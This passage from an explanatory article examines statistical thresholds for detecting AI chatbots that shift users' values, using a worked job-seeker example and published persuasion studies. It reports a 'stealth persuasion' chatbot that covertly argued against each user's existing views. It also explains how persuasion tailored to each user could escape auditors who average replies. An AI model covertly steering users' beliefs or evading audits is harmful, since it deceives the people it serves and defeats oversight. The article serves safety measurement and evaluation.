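| Google DeepMind's critical capability level | Capability | Power to change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm |
| xAI's manipulation assessment | Capability | Ability that someone could misuse |
| Counts of manipulative techniques | Conduct | Replies that contain a listed technique |
| FAR.AI's persuasion test | Conduct | Attempts to persuade people of harmful positions |
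| AI Act, Article 5 | Conduct and harm | Banned techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Harm | Risk of harm on a large scale |

None of the rules require anyone to measure value drift, and none of the published Gemini 3 results include such a measurement. Google DeepMind's critical level refers to beliefs and behaviour. Its finance study asked people how to divide their money to make the most profit, so a changed answer reflects a new belief about which fund will do better. The health study came closer by asking which of two supplements people preferred. But the model could change that preference by making one supplement sound more effective, and the researchers did not separately measure how much people cared about fast relief or avoiding side effects.

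Timing also limits the study. Participants had one conversation and answered the final questions immediately afterwards, which is when the experiments by Rahman, Hackenburg and their colleagues also found their largest effects. A follow-up survey would be hard to add because each session ended with a video and a compulsory quiz that explained the study's real purpose. Researchers who have misled people about health and money can hardly skip this debriefing, but a survey of the same people a month later would measure what remained of the AI's influence after the correction.

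## Which measures could serve as thresholds

An alert threshold is useful only if the people who set it understand its unit and know how often chance alone would trigger it. The trial used to measure the shift has to be affordable. The threshold should respond to lasting shifts, and a company shouldn't be able to stay below it by choosing questions or participants likely to show small shifts.

The table applies six possible rules to Ana and to the trial, in which 500 job-seekers used the chatbot and 500 did not. The trial's attributable shift was −$60. Ana's is −$180 if she would have drifted by −$20 without the chatbot, as the average control did. The cut-offs are invented, except for half a standard deviation, which is a common convention in medicine.

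| Rule | Alert if | Ana | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in d | Shift ÷ starting standard deviation is above 0.2 | Applies only to groups | 0.4: alert |
| Reliable change | Share of users with a reliable fall − share of controls is above 5 points | Index −1.72: not counted | 7 points: alert |
| Minimal important difference | Shift is above half a standard deviation ($75) | $180: alert | $60: no alert |
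| Cap on regret | Loss by the old preferences is above $100 a month | $300: alert | $28 on average: no alert |
| Multiple of drift | Shift ÷ natural drift is above 2 | 9: alert | 3: alert |
| Influence budget | Weekly gaps from the controls add up to over $250, or any gap is above $50 | Applies only to groups | $270 in total, largest gap $60: alert |

Ana exceeds three of the four cut-offs that apply to one person, and the trial exceeds four of the six. Small changes to the cut-offs would reverse several of these results, so it matters who chooses each cut-off and why.

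### Standard deviations and reliable changes

A cut-off in d works with any scale, but d depends on how much the people in a particular study vary. If a company recruited job-seekers with more varied priorities, so that the standard deviation rose from $150 to $300, the same −$60 shift would give a d of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Researchers usually choose the cut-off by convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive reason to call a change negligible, so it used d = 0.10. The first threshold for value drift would probably have to be a similar stopgap.

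Counting reliable changes discards information, because it records only whether each person's change passed the cut-off. In the trial, the difference between the group averages is eight times its standard error, while the difference between the shares of people with a reliable fall is about four times its standard error. A comparison of shares therefore needs about four times as many participants to be equally precise.

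Counting reliable falls works better than averaging the shift when a chatbot strongly affects a few people. Suppose 5% of users stop valuing social benefit altogether, a fall of about $300, and the rest don't change. The average shift would be only $15, or 1.9 times its standard error, which a test at the usual 5% level would miss. The excess of reliable falls would be 2.6 times its standard error, which the same test would detect. However, a company could reduce the count by using a less reliable questionnaire, so a rule based on the count has to specify the questionnaire. If reliability were 0.46 instead of 0.7, the trial's excess would drop from 7 points to 4, below the cut-off.

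### Borrowing the minimal important difference

Clinical researchers often judge a treatment against the minimal important difference, the smallest change that matters by some outside standard. The anchor-based method uses patients' reports as that standard. Researchers average the score changes of patients who report a minimal but important change, as *A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials* explains. For back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients describe themselves as "slightly better" instead of "equal".

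Distribution-based methods calculate the threshold from the scores alone. Common choices are half a standard deviation, which is $75 for Ana's price, and one standard error of measurement, which is $82. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) object in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* that some of these methods only establish what change a questionnaire can detect, and they prefer anchors, which include a definition of importance. In Ana's case, a fall of $100 would be important by the half-standard-deviation rule but still indistinguishable from noise, because her price would have to fall by $228 to count as a reliable change.

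The two methods often give similar numbers. *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients*, an analysis of a quality-of-life questionnaire, found that most anchor-based values for changes within a group were between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. In Ana's units that is $45 to $75, so the trial's $60 could be above or below the threshold. The values for comparing two groups were sometimes much smaller. For patients' ability to work and pursue hobbies, the smallest improvement that mattered was 15 points within a group but only 7 points between groups. An alert threshold for an attributable shift needs the between-group value, because that shift is measured by comparing users with controls.

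Anchors are harder to find for values than for pain. Patients usually know whether they hurt less, but someone whose priorities have gradually changed may not notice. People's sense of how much they have changed can also conflict with their ratings, as it did for most of McPhail and Haines's hospital patients. A decision might be a better anchor than a feeling. For example, the price needs to fall by $60 before Ana chooses C over B, but that figure would differ for another set of offers.

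Even a good anchor can give a biased number. Suppose job-seekers say they care "a little less" about social benefit whenever their price falls by $50 to $150. If the chatbot is weak, most of the people who give that answer will have prices that fell by only a little over $50, and the average drop might be $70. With a more persuasive chatbot, it might be $120. *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution* (Vach and Saxer, 2024) warns about this problem, because a value meant for comparing treatments shouldn't depend on the treatment used to derive it. A company that calibrated its threshold on its most persuasive model would get a higher threshold, so its models could shift preferences further without crossing it.

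In medicine, the American drug regulator, the FDA, publishes guidance on how to define meaningful change in patients' reports. Researchers can also check an anchor-based value against a published credibility checklist, but *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of questionnaires on urinary incontinence, reports no known equivalent for distribution-based values. No regulator has published a minimal important difference for an AI system's effect on values.

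### Caps on money, drift and accumulated influence

A cap on regret has the clearest unit. A regulator or court could set the cap by deciding how large a monthly loss counts as significant harm, as it might for a misleading financial product. Suppose all job-seekers face Ana's four offers and value pay and free time as she does. Their true prices for a benefit point average $300, with a standard deviation of $125 once measurement error is removed. If the chatbot lowers every price by $60, about 18% of users switch from B to C. By their old preferences, each of these users loses about $150 a month, or $28 averaged over all users.

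Regret misses shifts that don't change a choice, and it also depends on the options offered. A company could keep it low by testing its chatbot on decisions between nearly equal options.

Another option is to measure influence against natural drift. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers investigate any system whose users' preferences end up far from where natural drift would have taken them. They accept that this would penalise some harmless systems, because nobody can list every acceptable way for preferences to change.

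Expressing this idea as a multiple of drift creates problems. If the controls' price had fallen by $2 instead of $20, the same −$60 shift would be 30 times the drift instead of 3 times. Estimates of drift are also noisy. With 500 controls, a true drift of −$20 could easily appear as −$10 or −$30, which would change the multiple to 6 or 2. The rule would also allow larger shifts in people whose preferences already change quickly. Kanwal and Tran describe adolescents as especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence, so teenagers might get the least protection.

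Kanwal and Tran's own proposal limits the gap between users' average preferences and a baseline, measured at each step. An acceptable system has to meet two conditions:

sum of all the gaps ≤ B

every single gap ≤ δmax

B is the total influence budget, and δmax is the largest gap allowed at any step. Suppose the gap between chatbot users and controls grows by $7.50 a week until it reaches $60 in the eighth week. If δmax is $50 and B is $250, the chatbot would exceed δmax in week seven, when the gap is $52.50, and B in week eight, when the weekly gaps add up to $270.

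The sum has the advantage of counting lasting shifts more heavily. A $60 gap that lasts eight weeks uses $480 of the budget, while one that closes after a week uses $60.

Kanwal and Tran describe the single-step limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts the total distance from the baseline at each moment. A $45 shift in one week would be acceptable, while a shift of $7.50 a week would eventually exceed the limit. Controlling speed would require a cap on how much the distance grows from one week to the next.

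The budget also depends on how often researchers measure. Daily surveys would produce a sum about seven times as large as weekly ones. Noise counts toward the budget too, because distances are never negative and so random errors don't cancel out. With 500 people in each group, noise would add about $6 a week, or $47 in eight weeks, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Kanwal and Tran leave B, δmax, the measure of distance and the baseline as open research questions. The choice of baseline alone could decide the result. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. If a human career adviser lowered job-seekers' prices by $50 more than natural drift, the chatbot's shift of −$60 would become −$10 when measured against the adviser.

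### How many people a trial needs

Whichever unit a threshold uses, the trial has to be large enough to detect a shift of that size. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it becomes:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

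The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

Measuring preferences before the intervention as well as after it reduces the number of people a study needs, because the first measurement explains some of the differences between people's final answers. If the two measurements have a correlation of ρ, an analysis that adjusts for the first needs 1 − ρ² times as many people as one that uses only the final answers. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the required sample by 64%.

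| Effect to detect (d) | No earlier measurement | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (one openly persuasive conversation) | 120 | 90 | 44 |
| 0.10 (the 43-country study's cut-off) | 1,570 | 1,180 | 570 |
| 0.034 (eight weeks of stealth persuasion) | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 |

All the figures are for one group, so a trial with a control group needs twice as many people. The last column is optimistic, because Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 across 464 correlations from 20 health trials, with lower correlations at longer follow-ups. They also show that subtracting each person's first score from the second is less efficient than adjusting for the first score. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

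Velez and colleagues collected six earlier measurements of each person's opinion, which helped them reach a standard error of 0.018 with 2,566 respondents. With that standard error, a two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05. They paid participants up to $4 for each week of conversations and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, a study with two groups of 13,600 people would cost about $1.1 million, not counting recruitment. A large AI company can afford that and can recruit from its own users, whereas Velez and colleagues had to email almost five million voters to get 3,160 participants.

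Testing whether a shift lasts requires many more participants. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion described earlier, about 14% of the effect remained after ten months. If an effect of d = 0.36 faded as much, it would fall to 0.05, and a trial would need about 6,200 people per group instead of 120. But a threshold based on immediate answers would not distinguish fading effects from lasting ones. The effect of the chatbots tested by Rahman and colleagues would exceed a d of 0.2 right after the conversation, yet there would be no clear effect one task later, whereas Teng and colleagues reported effects on moral judgments that were still large after two weeks.

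### False alarms from testing many values

A questionnaire with 19 values and one overall score gives a company 20 chances to find an effect. If the chatbot changes nothing and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This calculation assumes the tests are independent. Answers about different values tend to be related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still far above 5%. Repeated monitoring has the same problem. A company that ran one independent test a month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

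The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25%. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a given effect. Velez and colleagues used Holm's method, which is slightly less strict because it applies the full correction only to the strongest result and progressively weaker corrections to the others. Their result for participants' suspicion that the chatbot was trying to persuade them had a p-value of about 0.005 before correction and 0.049 after. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also corrects for the number of tests.

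Choosing one main measure in advance avoids most of the drawbacks of testing all 19 values. A company worried about declining concern for others could set its threshold on that value alone and treat unexpected changes in the other 18 as reasons for a second trial.

### What it takes to declare a model safe

A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a model is safe. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend equivalence testing to check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

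Researchers first choose the largest effect they would consider negligible in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true effect above the upper bound and the other to rule out one below the lower bound. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. Drug researchers use this method to decide whether two drugs are equivalent, requiring the interval for the ratio between them to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

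The 90% interval for the effect of stealth persuasion runs from 0.004 to 0.064 standard deviations. With bounds of ±0.10, the chatbot would pass, even though its effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test Velez and colleagues had planned. With bounds of ±0.05, the result would be inconclusive.

Rahman and colleagues' trial doesn't show whether the shift had disappeared by the next task. The largest of the later estimates was 0.10 standard deviations. If it was about as precise as the estimates made straight after the conversations, its 90% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35, so the trial can't rule out a remaining effect nearly as large as that of an openly persuasive conversation. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor is similarly imprecise. If its standard error was 5 percentage points, as estimated earlier, its 90% interval would extend 8 points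 either side of the result, so the study could not have established equivalence within narrower bounds.

Equivalence testing also discourages small trials, because the company has to prove that the effect is negligible and a small trial will nearly always fail to do so. When an alert instead requires proof of a harmful effect, a company can avoid the alert by recruiting too few people to prove anything. If a chatbot has no effect, its trial would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing with bounds of ±0.10, or about 1,300 if the analysis adjusts for an earlier measurement correlated at 0.5 with the final one.

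The bounds still need a justification. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, an attempt to replicate a brain-stimulation experiment, sets its bound at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This is reasonable for judging whether the original evidence was convincing, but it would make a poor safety standard because smaller studies would produce more permissive thresholds. An earlier study with 50 people per group would give a bound of about 0.30, and one with 500 would give about 0.10. A bound based on a minimal important difference or a cap on regret would at least be tied to something people care about.

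### Matching the measure to the stage

Developers could test for preference shifts while building a model, in a trial before release, and once people are using it. The three main ways of measuring a shift suit different stages.

| Measure | Early screening | Trial before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Weak: simulated users risk no money, and small pilots give imprecise prices | Strong for a single trade-off, with a unit that helps people judge harm | Difficult, because changes in income also change prices |
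| Utility distances | Useful for ranking versions of a model | Useful for finding unexpected shifts, after correcting for noise | Weak unless the options and control group stay the same |
| Surveys | Useful for finding large immediate effects | Strong for broad values, especially with a delayed follow-up | Strong if a comparable control group also answers |

Simulated users can help a company rank versions of a chatbot in early screening, but Carroll and colleagues' results show that they are a poor basis for a fixed threshold. A company should run a trial with people after a worrying result, and shouldn't treat a reassuring result as a substitute for that trial.

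Surveys are the best basis for a threshold before release because they cover values that apply to many decisions and can reach enough people for an equivalence test. The test should use answers given weeks after the last conversation. Willingness to pay could then help translate a shift in the survey score into dollars. The trial should also measure beliefs in both groups.

After release, a company could randomly assign some consenting users to a version without a new feature, such as memory of earlier conversations, and survey both groups every few months. Comparing the groups estimates the effect of the feature, not of the whole chatbot.

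Outsiders can monitor a chatbot's replies more easily than its effects on people's attitudes, which Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants to measure. They point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could send it the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes. Their chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. An auditor who ran 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, but would also need to know how often an ordinary chatbot raises the subject.

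However, audits can miss persuasion that is tailored to each user. The stealth chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so an auditor who averaged its replies across users might have found no overall bias. To detect this, auditors would need accounts with different histories and opinions.

### Whether to fix a number at all

Tomek and colleagues argue that people can scrutinize a bound that is stated and justified, even when the choice is partly subjective. A company that chooses its bound after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to call them acceptable. An alert threshold only triggers closer assessment, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if it blocked a release, and it is reasonable to set the threshold low.

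But a threshold based on individual harm can miss the harm a chatbot does to a society. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm. Whether it adds up depends on the decision. If a chatbot lowered job-seekers' prices by $5 instead of $60, about 1.4% of them would switch from B to C. Each would lose only about $12 a month, judged by their old preferences, because people who switch after such a small shift were already almost indifferent. Averaged over all users, the loss would be 18 cents a month, about 1/150 of the loss from the $60 shift.

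In an election, the votes of people who were almost indifferent count as much as anyone else's. If 1.4% of voters changed sides, they could decide a close result. A political threshold therefore needs to account for how many people use the chatbot as well as how much it shifts each user's preferences. For example, a rise of 1 percentage point in one side's support among users would raise its overall support by 0.1 points if a tenth of voters used the chatbot, and by 0.5 points if half did. Effects this small are very hard to measure. The stealth chatbot's estimated effect on support for basic income payments was 1 point, but the confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7.

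A fixed threshold also counts welcome and unwelcome shifts the same way, even if Ana asked the chatbot to help change her priorities. Carroll and colleagues warn against building systems that try to keep people's preferences static. Kanwal and Tran propose asking people to judge the whole process afterwards, but someone who has been manipulated may approve of the result.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges influence by how closely its effects resemble those of deliberative polling, a process that many people consider legitimate. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts with competing views. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most participants discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest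 discussed travel. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on 65 proposals with the changes in the polls.

Policy conversations with the AI models tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation had, while conversations about travel did not. However, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but did not shrink in the AI conversations.

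This comparison could help explain an alert once a trial has found a large shift. If job-seekers who discussed their options with several independent advisers also came to care less about social benefit, the chatbot's influence on Ana would look less suspicious, though this would not show that the chatbot had used fair means. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers shouldn't train models to score well on their benchmark, because a model could produce the same changes of opinion through a process very different from deliberation.
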